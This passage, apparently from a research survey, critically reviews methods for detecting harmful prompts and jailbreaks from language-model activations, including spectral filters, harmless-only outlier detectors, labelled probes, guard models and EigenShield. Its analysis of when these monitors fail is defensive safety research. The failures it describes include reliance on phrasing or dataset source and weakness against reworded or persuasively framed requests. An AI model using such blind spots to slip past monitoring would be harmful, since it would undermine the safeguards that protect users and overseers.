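Choi and colleagues suggest that some pairs labelled harmless still weaken a model's safety training, and that SAFT removes them. This would make sense if the score depends mainly on the question. SAFT would then remove pairs with risky questions whatever the answer, including pairs whose answers a labeller would accept but that still train the model to engage with such requests.

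The amount of training data may also have affected the result. Random removal lowered harmfulness from 40.9 to 37.5 at this contamination rate, so fine-tuning on less data evidently does less damage. The perfect filter removes 900 pairs and SAFT with one direction removes about 980, a difference too small to matter. With four directions, however, SAFT would remove about 1,570, and Choi and colleagues used the validation set to choose between one and four. A fair comparison would require deleting harmless-labelled pairs at random until both training sets were the same size.

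The difference of 2.4 points is also small. SAFT's score had a standard deviation of 0.8 over three runs, and the perfect filter's result has no reported standard deviation. We therefore have only weak evidence that the top eigenvector finds harm that human labels miss.

### VLMGuard

Contamination of 10% to 30% is far above what most operators would expect. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *VLMGuard*, went down to 0.5% in their main experiments, and their 2026 revision adds many checks on the results. The system restores the second stage:

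1. Record the activation of each prompt's last token at one layer, and subtract the average over the mixture.
2. Compute HaloScope's weighted score κ for every prompt.
3. Label the prompts above a threshold harmful and the rest harmless.
4. Train a small neural network on these guessed labels, and use it to score new prompts.

Fang and colleagues added the last step because the raw score is sensitive to wording. They translated harmless prompts into another language and back, which changed the phrasing but kept the meaning. The paraphrases had systematically higher raw scores than the originals and overlapped much more with harmful prompts. They point out that the top directions can also track a prompt's phrasing, length and template. The trained network separated the paraphrases from the harmful prompts much better than the raw score did, and it outperformed the raw score in all three test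 settings.

The table gives the main results. LLaVA and Qwen are the two vision-language models, each with about 7 billion parameters.

| Source of the prompts | Harmless prompts in mixture | Harmful prompts in mixture | AUROC, LLaVA | AUROC, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV and GPT4V-Caption | 16,023 | 80 | 0.966 | 0.981 |
| VLGuard and MLLMGuard | 977 | 4 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| VLGuard and MSSBench | 1,275 | 6 | 0.905 | 0.920 |
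| Average | | | 0.930 | 0.948 |

For comparison, GPT-5.4 averaged an AUROC of 0.894 when asked to rate how likely each prompt was to produce an unsafe answer. VLMGuard did better with a larger model, reaching 0.975 on the VLGuard and MSSBench prompts with the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen. On the same prompts without images, it reached only 0.797 with a text-only Qwen model, perhaps because some of these requests are harmful only in combination with the picture.

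On VLGuard and MLLMGuard, the Qwen version detected 74.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. If 0.5% of real traffic were harmful, about 27% of the detector's alarms would be correct. Fang and colleagues also report that it detected 33% at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but that figure is unreliable because the test set has only 558 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.18%.

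### What the proposition requires

The paper's Proposition 3.3 offers a mathematical reason for the method to work. Using only the top eigenvector, it states that the average score of harmful prompts exceeds that of harmless ones by roughly

(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² − C

where C is a constant. The proposition is informal, and an appendix supplies the conditions. Neither group may have a variance above σ² in any direction. The gap must also satisfy

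ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≥ 2 × (largest variance within the groups)

where the variance within the groups is the average of their two covariance matrices, weighted by size. At least half of the gap's squared length then lies along the top eigenvector, and the difference between the average scores is at least

½(1 − 2ε)‖Δ‖² − 2σ²

If the largest variance within the groups is σ², the second condition requires a gap of 6.5σ at ε = 5% and 20σ at ε = 0.5%. These gaps are smaller than those in Lemma 3.1, but the conclusion is weaker. It only compares two averages, and a few extreme prompts can raise an average even if most harmful prompts score no higher than harmless ones. Tran and colleagues' guarantee, by contrast, limits the share of each group on the wrong side of a threshold.

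VLMGuard uses several directions, so the appendix extends the result to the top k. The difference is then at least

(1 − 2ε)α_k‖Δ‖² − 2kσ²

where α_k is the share of the gap's squared length that lies within those k directions. This still describes a score without weights, while the system's own score has them. In practice the weights helped, raising Qwen's AUROC by between 0.02 and 0.04.

Fang and colleagues measured α_k on real activations. At ε = 0.5%, the top three directions contained 56% to 65% of the gap's squared length, and the top ten contained 80% to 89%. They take this as support for the theory, which assumes that harmful prompts add enough variance to pull the top directions towards the gap. But α_k could also be high because the gap happens to lie along directions in which harmless prompts already vary a lot. If ten directions hold most of the variance in a set of activations,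 even the difference between two random groups of harmless prompts will lie mostly within those ten. The appendix doesn't report α_k for random groups of harmless prompts as a baseline.

Some evidence supports the first cause. At ε = 5%, the share within the top three directions rose to between 80% and 94%, so adding harmful prompts did move the leading directions towards the gap. We can infer little from this about ε = 0.5%, where two of the three mixtures contain only four or six harmful prompts.

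### Too few harmful prompts to shape the spectrum

Qwen's AUROC was 0.920 with six harmful prompts in the mixture and still 0.882 with only one among 1,275 harmless prompts.

Contamination is then about 0.08%. One prompt would have to lie about 36σ from the harmless average to add as much variance as the harmless prompts have in their widest direction, where σ is their standard deviation in that direction. The condition in the appendix would require about 50σ. Even then, the top eigenvector would point towards that prompt's particular topic, picture and wording, and there is no reason for it to point towards harmful prompts in general. The leading directions must therefore come almost entirely from the harmless prompts.

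The guessed labels lead to a similar conclusion. In the mixture with six harmful prompts, the score flagged 20 prompts, of which five were harmful, so three-quarters of the prompts the network was trained to treat as harmful were harmless. Fang and colleagues also tried much lower thresholds. When they flagged 40% of the mixture, or about 510 prompts, at most six of those could have been harmful, yet the AUROC was still above 0.90. A network trained this way mostly learns to distinguish high-scoring harmless prompts from low-scoring ones. That difference, whatever it is, also separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in the test set.

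The method still worked when 90% of the mixture was harmful, with an AUROC of 0.958, even though the theory predicts failure there. At that proportion, the overall mean lies close to the harmful average, so the gap by itself would give harmless prompts the higher scores. In the formula, the factor (1 − 2ε) becomes negative once more than half of the mixture is harmful. The method labels high-scoring prompts harmful regardless, so something other than the gap must have given harmful prompts the higher scores.

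The detector's success on unusual harmless inputs is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Fang and colleagues added 200 prompts from MMMU, a benchmark of questions that require expert knowledge, to the mixture with six harmful prompts, and another 200 to the test set. By a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the MMMU activations were further from the ordinary harmless ones (0.97) than the harmful activations were (0.74), yet the trained network gave the MMMU prompts low scores.

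The 200 MMMU prompts made up 13.5% of that mixture and the harmful prompts 0.4%. At equal displacement from the rest of the mixture, the MMMU group would add about 29 times as much variance. If the most displaced group determined the top directions, MMMU prompts should have received the highest scores and filled the set that the network was trained to classify as harmful. The distance measure also responds to differences in spread, so the average MMMU activation may be less displaced than 0.97 suggests, but it would have to be much less displaced to explain the result.

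Harmful prompts in the mixture do help the detector somewhat. At ε = 10%, with 142 of them, the AUROC rose to 0.967. When Fang and colleagues kept the six harmful prompts and reduced the harmless ones from 1,275 to 100, it rose from 0.920 to 0.978. Both changes increase ε, so both results are consistent with the covariance formula. The second result implies that collecting more ordinary traffic would make an operator's detector worse. Still, the detector achieved most of its performance with only one harmful prompt in the mixture.

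### Spread and labels

One possible explanation is that harmful prompts vary more than harmless ones along the same directions. The harmless set might consist largely of simple requests about pictures, while the harmful set covers fraud, violence, medical advice and other topics. Suppose the two groups have the same average (Δ = 0), but harmful prompts have three times the standard deviation along one leading direction. If both groups are normally distributed, the squared projection has an AUROC of 0.80. With three such directions, the AUROC rises to 0.95. The defender could find these directions from harmless prompts alone, so detection would work almost as well with one harmful prompt in the mixture as with many. Greater spread would also explain why harmful prompts could still score higher when they were the majority.

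A detector that relies on spread would be much less useful on real traffic than in these tests, because ordinary users' requests probably vary more than those in the harmless half of a benchmark. The MMMU test is some evidence against this worry, but it adds only one kind of unfamiliar request.

The 100 labelled examples may also explain part of the result. Fang and colleagues used them to choose the layer and the number of directions by AUROC, and the threshold by accuracy averaged over the two classes. They describe this set as about 0.6% of the size of the unlabelled data, which is true for the largest mixture, but it is about 10% of the size of the smallest. A sample of 100 prompts drawn at ε = 0.5% would usually contain no harmful prompts, which would leave AUROC undefined, so the labelled set must be richer in harmful prompts than the mixture. If only a tenth of the labelled set is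 harmful, it contains more harmful prompts than two of the three mixtures.

A defender who uses labels to choose the layer and the number of directions can end up with a working detector even if no harmful prompt influenced the singular vectors. Each combination ranks the prompts differently, and among dozens or hundreds of rankings, some will place harmful prompts near the top. The defender can then use the labels to find those rankings. In Fang and colleagues' tests, AUROC was highest at intermediate layers and dropped towards the last ones. On LLaVA, reading the output of the attention step instead of the whole layer raised AUROC from 0.871 to 0.905 on VLGuard and MSSBench. Fang and colleagues apparently used these same test results to pick the better location for each model.

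A hundred labels might be enough to train a good detector directly. Llorente-Saguer's best method did well with 100 labelled prompts of each class, though on different and probably easier data. Fang and colleagues compare VLMGuard with GuardRank, a fully supervised detector that scored 0.980, 0.922 and 0.881 in the three settings on LLaVA. VLMGuard came close in the first two and did better in the third. But GuardRank is a separate system, so the comparison doesn't show how well a probe trained on the same activations and the 100 validation labels would do.

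The most informative experiment would be to run VLMGuard on a mixture with no harmful prompts, using the same validation set. If the AUROC stayed near 0.88, the variation among harmless prompts and the validation labels would account for nearly all of the result obtained with one harmful prompt. If it fell towards 0.5, that one prompt would matter far more than the variance calculation implies.

### Differences between source datasets

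In the first of VLMGuard's three settings, every harmless prompt comes from a collection of image captions and every harmful one from a collection of jailbreaks. A detector can do well there by recognising which collection a prompt came from. AUROCs are also highest in this setting.

Labelled probes are known to lose accuracy on datasets left out of training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of harmful and harmless inputs. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when they came from a dataset left out of training. A separate classifier identified which dataset an input came from with 96.6% accuracy. Probe accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that each contained both harmful and harmless inputs.

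In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined what such probes learn. Their probes were over 98% accurate on familiar datasets, but a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was usually over 95% accurate too. They then had GPT-4o make the content of each harmful request innocent while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these rewritten requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the requests as harmless in the cases tested. The probes had evidently learned how harmful requests in these datasets are usually worded.

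Fang and colleagues checked for source effects by running VLMGuard on VLGuard alone, which supplies both harmless and harmful prompts. The AUROC with Qwen was 0.911, so differences between collections can't be the main explanation for that result. The VLGuard and MSSBench setting may also be partly protected from source effects. Its harmless set has exactly 376 more prompts than the VLGuard-only set, and MSSBench contains 376 harmless prompts, which suggests that both collections supplied prompts of both kinds. A detector trained on the mixture with four harmful prompts also transferred well, reaching 0.948 on the captions and jailbreaks.

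Using a single source does not remove every shortcut, because a dataset's harmful and harmless prompts can be different types of request. In the examples that Fang and colleagues publish from VLGuard, the harmful prompts ask for medical or financial advice and the harmless ones ask for a description of the same image. A detector that only distinguished advice from description would classify these examples correctly. It would probably transfer to the captions and jailbreaks too, since a caption request also asks for a description. The paraphrasing test doesn't rule this out, because it reworded harmless prompts without making them resemble harmful ones. Rewrites like those of Wang and colleagues would be a better check.

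Shortcuts may not be the only reason that detectors do worse on new datasets. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) point out that the earlier study found no evidence that the dataset-specific features it identified caused the drop. Their own experiments suggest that harmful prompts from different sources can be displaced in different directions. On Gemma, a probe tested on a source left out of training had an AUROC of 0.74, which rose to 0.93 when they appended a short instruction asking the model to classify the input. On Llama and Qwen, the AUROC was already 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction.

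Scattered directions weaken the spectral signal, as in the earlier example of ten kinds of harmful prompt. If the instruction brings those directions together on some models, it might also help an SVD find them. The instruction adds only 29 tokens to each prompt, and an operator could append it without knowing which prompts are harmful.

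## Flagging prompts with only harmless examples to compare against

VLMGuard may have worked mainly by learning how harmless prompts vary, with some help from labels. A simpler design drops the unlabelled mixture and uses only prompts known to be harmless. The operator measures what is normal among them and flags any new prompt that departs from it. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried a version of this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using outlier scores to reject harmful requests.

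This approach requires no harmful examples, and it might detect a new kind of attack as easily as a familiar one. But it works only if harmful prompts are more unusual than nearly all harmless ones, and ordinary users sometimes make very strange requests.

### LatentBiopsy

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, March 2026) introduced a detector of this kind called LatentBiopsy. It works in four steps:

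1. Record the last token's activation at one layer for 200 harmless prompts, and find the top eigenvector.
2. Measure the angle θ between each harmless activation and that direction.
3. Fit a bell curve to these angles, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.
4. Measure θ for a new prompt, and score how unlikely that angle is under the bell curve.

The score is the negative log-likelihood, which equals

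(θ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

plus a constant. It therefore ranks prompts by how many standard deviations their angle lies from the typical harmless angle, in either direction.

Unlike in spectral signatures, the top eigenvector here is computed from harmless prompts alone, so harmful prompts can't pull it towards the direction that separates the two groups. It only describes how harmless prompts differ from one another, and the detector relies on the activations of harmful prompts being at an abnormal angle to it.

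Llorente-Saguer tested six small models: the base, instruction-tuned and "abliterated" versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3.5-0.8B. The abliterated versions have had the refusal direction removed from their weights. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a list of direct harmful instructions, and the ordinary ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The AUROC for separating the two was between 0.937 and 0.964. He also compared the harmful prompts with XSTest's harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The AUROC for that comparison was 1.000 on every model.

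With only about 100 harmless prompts, the detector reached an AUROC above 0.90 at nearly all layers. Using more than one eigenvector reduced the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06. Llorente-Saguer chose the layer using the harmful test prompts, so the detector still depended on harmful examples for that choice.

Strangely, the angles for harmful prompts varied little on both instruction-tuned models, but their average was higher than that of harmless prompts on Qwen3.5 and lower on Qwen2.5. On Qwen3.5, harmless prompts averaged 67° with a standard deviation of 15°, while harmful prompts averaged 103° with a standard deviation of less than 2°. On Qwen2.5, harmless prompts averaged 101° and harmful prompts averaged 75°, with the harmful angles again varying by only about 2°.

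This tight cluster limits how useful the detector could be. On the Qwen3.5 model the AUROC was 0.950, so a random harmless prompt outscores a random harmful one 5% of the time. Since the harmful prompts all have nearly the same score, about 5% of harmless prompts must score above the cluster. Any threshold low enough to catch most of the harmful prompts would flag these too. If 0.5% of traffic were harmful, only about 9% of flagged prompts would be harmful. At a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold would probably be above the cluster, and the detector would miss nearly all harmful prompts.

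Requests about malware, fraud and weapons also have almost identical angles, which is odd. Llorente-Saguer's explanation was that AdvBench prompts follow a narrow template, so their activations at the last token are nearly identical.

### A full stop at the end of the prompt

Llorente-Saguer had already found the punctuation flaw in AdvBench and Alpaca during his April study of 12 models. By his count, every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop, while only 0.1% of Alpaca prompts end in punctuation. He stripped the final punctuation from every prompt before the new tests.

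The March results probably depended on this difference. LatentBiopsy reads the last token, so it may have read a full stop in every harmful prompt and an ordinary word in nearly every Alpaca prompt. That would explain why the harmful angles were so similar. It could also explain the perfect separation from XSTest, whose prompts are questions and don't end in full stops. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* does not mention whether Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation, but running LatentBiopsy again with and without the punctuation would show whether it affected the results.

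The April study included two detectors that use only harmless examples. One measures the angle between an activation and the average harmless activation. The other projects the activation onto the top eigenvector of the harmless set. The table compares their AUROCs with LatentBiopsy's on AdvBench and Alpaca.

| Model | LatentBiopsy, March | Angle from harmless average, April | Top eigenvector, April |
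|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base | 0.959 | 0.546 | 0.582 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.942 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, abliterated | 0.937 | 0.617 | 0.577 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, base | 0.964 | 0.582 | 0.646 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, instruction-tuned | 0.950 | 0.625 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, abliterated | 0.952 | 0.643 | 0.568 |

The drop is large, but this comparison can't show how much of it came from the missing full stops, because other things changed too. The April detectors used max-pooling across all tokens instead of the last token, and neither used the bell curve from step 3. Llorente-Saguer chose each layer to suit a labelled method, which may have put the harmless-only detectors at a disadvantage. The abliterated Qwen3.5 model also came from a different developer.

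### Worse than a random direction

The full April test set also included harmful prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and counted XSTest questions as harmless. The next table gives averages over all 12 models and includes three detectors that learned from 100 labelled examples of each class.

| Detector | Harmful examples used | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction optimised for ranking | 100 | 0.982 | 0.797 |
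| Difference between the class averages | 100 | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Angle from an optimised direction | 100 | 0.962 | 0.607 |
| Top eigenvector of harmless prompts | 0 | 0.665 | 0.011 |
| Angle from the harmless average | 0 | 0.606 | 0.003 |
| Random direction | 0 | 0.641 | 0.032 |

Neither harmless-only detector exceeded an AUROC of 0.78 on any model. On average, they ranked prompts about as well as a random direction did. A random direction scores above 0.5 here because it aligns a little, by chance, with the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and because Llorente-Saguer reversed the sign of any score whose AUROC was below 0.5.

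The angle detector caught only 0.3% of the harmful prompts (a TPR of 0.003). Flagging 1% of prompts at random would catch about 1% of the harmful ones, more than three times as many. The prompts with the most extreme angles were nearly all harmless. On 11 of the 12 models, the random direction also caught more harmful prompts than either harmless-only detector, although all the numbers were small.

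The top eigenvector fails here because it is almost perpendicular to the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, at 82° on average. Projecting onto it keeps only about a seventh of the gap's length, and harmless prompts vary most along this direction.

The choice of harmless test prompts also mattered a lot. On the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 model, the angle detector separated each of the three harmful collections from XSTest with an AUROC of at least 0.957. Against Alpaca, its AUROC was never above 0.691, so testing only on XSTest would have suggested that it worked.

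A detector that uses only harmless examples might still perform better than the April methods if it measured displacement relative to normal variation, as Mahalanobis distance does. Neither April method did this.

### When every unfamiliar prompt is an attack

Mahalanobis distance looks nearly perfect on one benchmark. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted it to the activations of LLaVA, a vision-language model, on 414 harmless prompts, all from MM-Vet-v2, a collection of questions about images. Its AUROC on three collections of jailbreaks was 0.994, compared with 0.955 for JailDAM, an earlier detector that also learns only from harmless inputs.

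But the harmless test prompts were the remaining fifth of MM-Vet-v2. Every unfamiliar prompt in the test was therefore an attack, so a detector could do well by recognising prompts from MM-Vet-v2. The same method had an AUROC of 0.977 with embeddings from FLAVA, a general-purpose encoder for text and images, which suggests that the task required little information from the target model. Hua and colleagues examined this kind of detector further and found that it often mistook unfamiliar harmless prompts for attacks.

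Probability theory gives a reason to expect this. A harmless-only detector estimates how likely a prompt x would be among harmless prompts, p(x | harmless), and flags prompts for which this is low. By a standard result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for separating the two groups is the ratio

p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)

A detector that uses only the denominator treats any region of activation space with few harmless prompts as suspicious. This would be justified if harmful prompts were equally likely to appear anywhere in that space, but they probably gather in some regions. A harmless question in a rare language may lie in a region where neither group is common.

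### Adding harmful examples

Hua and colleagues' solution, representational contrastive scoring, approximates this ratio. It uses labelled examples of both kinds and works in three stages:

1. **Choose a layer.** Find the layer that best separates pairs of nearly identical harmless and harmful prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asks how to snipe bargains on a shopping site and the second asks how to snipe a person there.
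2. **Compress the activations.** Train a small neural network to reduce each activation to 256 dimensions, while keeping the harmless and harmful averages far apart.
3. **Compare distances.** Subtract the distance to the nearest harmful group from the distance to the nearest harmless group. A higher score means a more suspicious prompt.

One version fits a separate Gaussian to each source dataset and uses Mahalanobis distance in the third stage. The other uses the distance to the 50th-nearest example of each kind, which assumes no particular distribution.

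Suppose a harmless question in a rare language is 12 units from the nearest harmless group and 15 from the nearest harmful one. A harmful prompt is 8 units from the nearest harmless group and 3 from the nearest harmful one. A harmless-only detector gives them scores of 12 and 8, so it ranks the harmless question as more suspicious. Subtracting the distance to the nearest harmful group gives contrastive scores of −3 and 5, which correctly rank the harmful prompt as more suspicious.

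The disadvantage is that the score is less meaningful for attacks unlike any of the harmful examples. An attack 20 units from the nearest harmless group and 21 from the nearest harmful one would score −1 and probably pass, even though a harmless-only detector would flag it. Hua and colleagues tested their detectors on types of attack missing from the training data and report that both versions consistently beat strong earlier methods. New attacks may therefore usually resemble old ones closely enough for comparing against harmful examples to help.

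The compression stage may have another weakness. Its training also pulls examples from the same dataset together and pushes different datasets apart. Hua and colleagues do this to preserve the variety of the harmless data, but it rewards the network for recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

Labelled probes can have the same problem even without such a training objective. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested two probes, each trained on a different layer of the same model. The early-layer probe separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866, but separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of only 0.643. The middle-layer probe detected harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, but still separated the two harmless collections at 0.792.

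### What a hundred labels buy

The best detector in the April study is much simpler than contrastive scoring. Llorente-Saguer started from the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which estimates the mean gap Δ. He then adjusted its direction to increase the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt had the higher score. This raised average TPR at 1% FPR from 0.706 to 0.797. With the unadjusted difference, performance had nearly levelled off by 50 examples of each class.

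The direction, fitted using only AdvBench and Alpaca, also separated HarmBench and JailbreakBench from Alpaca, with average AUROCs of 0.961 and 0.962. The punctuation had been stripped, so full stops can't explain the separation.

The main alternative to reading activations is a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Llorente-Saguer ran several on his test set. WildGuard did better than any of his directions, with a TPR at 1% FPR of at least 0.975 for every pair of harmful and harmless collections. At the same FPR, ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, but only 15% to 31% when they came from XSTest. It evidently had trouble with harmless questions that contain alarming words.

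Guard models take more compute to run. Those in the test had 7 to 9 billion parameters and took 50 to 90 milliseconds per prompt, while reading and scoring an activation from a model already processing the prompt took about 4 milliseconds.

Guard models can also do poorly on attacks they weren't trained to recognise. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, a report from a company that sells security products for AI agents, compares a labelled probe on Llama-3.1-8B with two guard models from Meta. As in Fomin's experiments, the probe was never trained on the dataset it was tested on. The table shows the percentage of each kind of attack that each detector caught.

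| Type of input | Probe | Llama Guard 3 | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 64.7 | 97.4 | 36.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 59.5 | 28.9 | 48.5 |
| Indirect prompt injections | 53.1 | 27.4 | 37.3 |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 68.7 | 15.2 | 100.0 |
| Harmless business requests wrongly flagged | 3.7 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Llama Guard 3 caught almost every plain harmful request but fewer than a third of the jailbreaks. The probe had a similar false-positive rate, and its detection rate varied much less across the four types. This supports the earlier point that success on plain requests is weak evidence of success on jailbreaks. The table is less fair to Prompt Guard 2, which would presumably catch more if its threshold allowed as many false positives as the others.

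### Labelled probes on reworded prompts

A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can still depend on how a dataset's harmful prompts are usually worded. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 models with 2,248 reworded prompts. The harmful prompts were requests that others had rewritten in slang, with persuasive framing or with jailbreak tactics. The harmless prompts were ordinary requests rewritten with similar jailbreak tactics, and requests with one or two words changed to sound violent or criminal.

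On held-out prompts from familiar sources, all their activation-based detectors had AUROCs of at least 0.998, but the results were much worse on the reworded prompts. The table gives medians across the models. All the detectors except Llama Guard 3 learned from the same 2,000 labelled examples of each class. The last column is the share of harmful prompts caught when a detector flags the same share of harmless prompts as the model itself refuses (a median of 4.5%).

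| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network | Activations | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Linear classifier | Sentence embeddings | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Small neural network | Sentence embeddings | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Words and word pairs | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompt text | 0.811 | 39.5% |

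The model's own refusals caught 32.1%, so the linear probe added nothing overall. The probe also did no better overall than a linear classifier on sentence embeddings from a small, general-purpose text encoder. Its one clear advantage was on harmful requests framed persuasively, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's with 2,000 labels per class. With 500, the best activation-based detector did worse than the embedding classifier. The activations in these tests came from the last token of the user's instruction.

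Mishra and colleagues detected harmful prompts better using the last token before the model's reply. At that token, a simple comparison with the harmful and harmless averages caught 43.9% of harmful prompts. Their analysis suggests that this detector mainly measures whether the model is about to refuse, which would make it less useful for catching harmful requests that the model would answer.

These prompts are deliberately difficult, and real traffic also contains many plain requests. The results are still discouraging for harmless-only detection. If a probe trained on 2,000 harmful examples doesn't reliably separate reworded prompts, a detector with no harmful examples is unlikely to find the right direction by looking for unusual activations.

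### What companies use

The activation monitors that AI companies have described in detail, including the probes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, learn from labelled examples. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining linear probes with separate classifiers improved performance. According to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both deployed systems that use a probe as the first stage.

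A harmless-only detector with an AUROC near 0.65 is far too weak to be the first stage. The first stage doesn't need a very low false-positive rate, but it does have to rank harmful prompts well above most harmless ones.

### Testing a whole batch of traffic

A harmless reference set may be more useful for checking many prompts at once. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a 2026 paper, proposes comparing a model's activations on a batch of incoming prompts with its activations on a reference set free of attacks. It uses a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. The test is calibrated to limit how often it raises an alarm when the distribution has not changed.

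A gap too small to identify any single harmful prompt can still be detected across a batch. The harmful share shifts the batch average by εΔ, and the random variation of that average in each direction falls to σ/√n with n prompts, so even a tiny shift is detectable in a large enough batch.

We can estimate the size of batch needed for a simple test that compares averages. Suppose that harmless activations vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions and that the reference set is large enough to fix their average exactly. If the test responds when the squared distance between the averages is three standard deviations above its normal value, it needs

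nε²‖Δ‖² ≈ 270σ²

The table compares this with the number of prompts needed for the same gap to appear in the spectrum, according to the BBP threshold.

| Contamination rate | Gap | Prompts needed to compare averages | Prompts needed for the spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1σ | 109,000 | 1.8 million |
| 0.5% | 1σ | 10.9 million | 165 million |
| 0.5% | 11σ | 90,000 | 11,300 |

Comparing averages takes fewer prompts than using the spectrum when the gap is below about 4σ, because the signal in the averages grows with the gap's length, while random variation hides weak directions in the spectrum. Above 4σ, using the spectrum takes fewer prompts because the variance the gap adds grows with the square of the gap's length.

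The proposed test adapts to the data and identifies features in the activations that account for the difference. On a dataset of jailbreaks against Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features divided the jailbreaks into direct requests and prompts with elaborate scaffolding. The same division appeared in harmless data, so it partly reflects how people write prompts in general.

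Batch testing still can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless but unusual ones. If 5% of a day's prompts came from students revising for the same exam, and their activations were as far from the usual average as those of harmful prompts, comparing averages would show just as large a shift. The operator would have to inspect the features, or the prompts that score highest on them, to find out whether the prompts were harmful.

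## Random-matrix filtering and the spectra of attention graphs

Two other defences are also called spectral. One keeps only the part of an input that lies along high-variance directions, on the assumption that this part is trustworthy. The other examines how the tokens within a single prompt attend to each other, rather than how prompts differ. Neither method searches for outlying prompts along high-variance directions.

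### Keeping the strongest directions

In *EigenShield*, Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2026) start from the covariance matrix of embeddings of clean inputs. They assume that meaning produces a few large eigenvalues, while noise and adversarial changes mostly stay within the Marchenko–Pastur bulk, the range of eigenvalues expected from pure noise. Tran and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite, that an attacker's examples dominate the top eigenvector. The two assumptions suit different attacks, because a trigger repeated across hundreds of training images can add much more variance than a faint disturbance to one image.

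The defender first chooses a cut-off:

1. Find the directions whose eigenvalues lie above the bulk.
2. Give each one a stability score. In an earlier version of the work, Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2025) train a small network to reconstruct image features from the projection on that direction alone. They repeat this on ten different splits of the data, and a direction counts as stable if the reconstruction error varies little.
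3. Call the most stable 75% of these directions "causal", and set the cut-off at the smallest eigenvalue among them.

The filter then projects each new embedding e onto the directions with eigenvalues above the cut-off,

e_filtered = EEᵀe

where the columns of E are the retained eigenvectors. The model receives e_filtered in place of e. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmless prompts varied most along (1, −1). A filter that kept only this direction would move the harmful prompt at (2, 2) to (0, 0), but it would do the same to the harmless prompt at (1, 1).

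The stability score uses no harmful examples, so a direction can be stable and still carry harmful meaning. The cut-off also keeps some directions that the score marks as unstable. Suppose four directions have eigenvalues of 10, 8, 6 and 4, and only the one at 8 is unstable. The cut-off is then 4, so the unstable direction stays because its eigenvalue is above the cut-off.

The theory behind the filter requires attacks to be nearly at right angles to the directions it retains. In simulations by Darabi and colleagues, the filter cut the attack success rate from 80% to 5% when attacks were at right angles to those directions, but only to 20% at 60 degrees and 45% at 30 degrees. A harmful request in plain English has no separate disturbance to remove, because its harm lies in the meaning that the filter is supposed to preserve.

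One of the theorems is also wrong as stated. Its conclusion is that the estimated directions converge exactly to the true ones when dimensions and samples grow in proportion. But by Johnstone and Lu's formula, with as many samples as dimensions and a direction whose extra variance is five times the noise variance, the squared cosine between the true and estimated directions tends to 0.80 rather than 1.

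### Attack success and ordinary performance

Darabi and colleagues tested the filter on four language models (GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B) and five vision-language models. The table gives attack success rates for four of them.

| Model | No defence | Best other defence | EigenShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.3% | 25.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 81.6% | 24.7% | 19.2% |
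| MiniGPT-4 | 37.2% | 22.7% | 20.4% |

These reductions are large, especially for the language models, but it isn't clear that they come from removing adversarial directions. On Llama, the filter cut the success rates of two different attacks by similar amounts, from 85.7% to 16.9% for GCG and from 88.1% to 19.7% for TAP. GCG searches for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that breaks the model's refusal, while TAP uses a language model to write and refine readable jailbreaks. A filter that removed noise and kept meaning should have worked much better against GCG than against TAP.

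The drop in attack success on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 at the 75% setting is also puzzling, because keeping more directions lets more of any disturbance through and should raise attack success.

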